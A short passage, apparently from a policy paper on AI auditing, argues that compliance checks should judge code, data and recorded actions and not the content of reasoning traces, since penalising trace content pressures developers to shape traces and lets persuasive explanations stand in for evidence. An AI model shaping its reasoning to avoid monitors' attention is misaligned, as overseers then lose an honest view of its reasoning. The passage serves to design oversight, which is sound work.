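For this reason, the draft doesn't require traces, and no report passes or fails because of what a trace contains. The checker judges the code, the data and the recorded actions. Eigner and colleagues similarly give their auditor the original claims and the finished files but not the system's reasoning, so that a persuasive explanation can't replace evidence.

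A regulator may still want access to traces when it investigates an accident. It could require developers to keep the original traces and forbid them to use its findings about traces in training. Outsiders would find it hard to verify compliance, and a developer could learn indirectly which remarks attract attention. Ensuring that penalties don't depend on what traces contain reduces the pressure on developers to shape them, but can't remove it.
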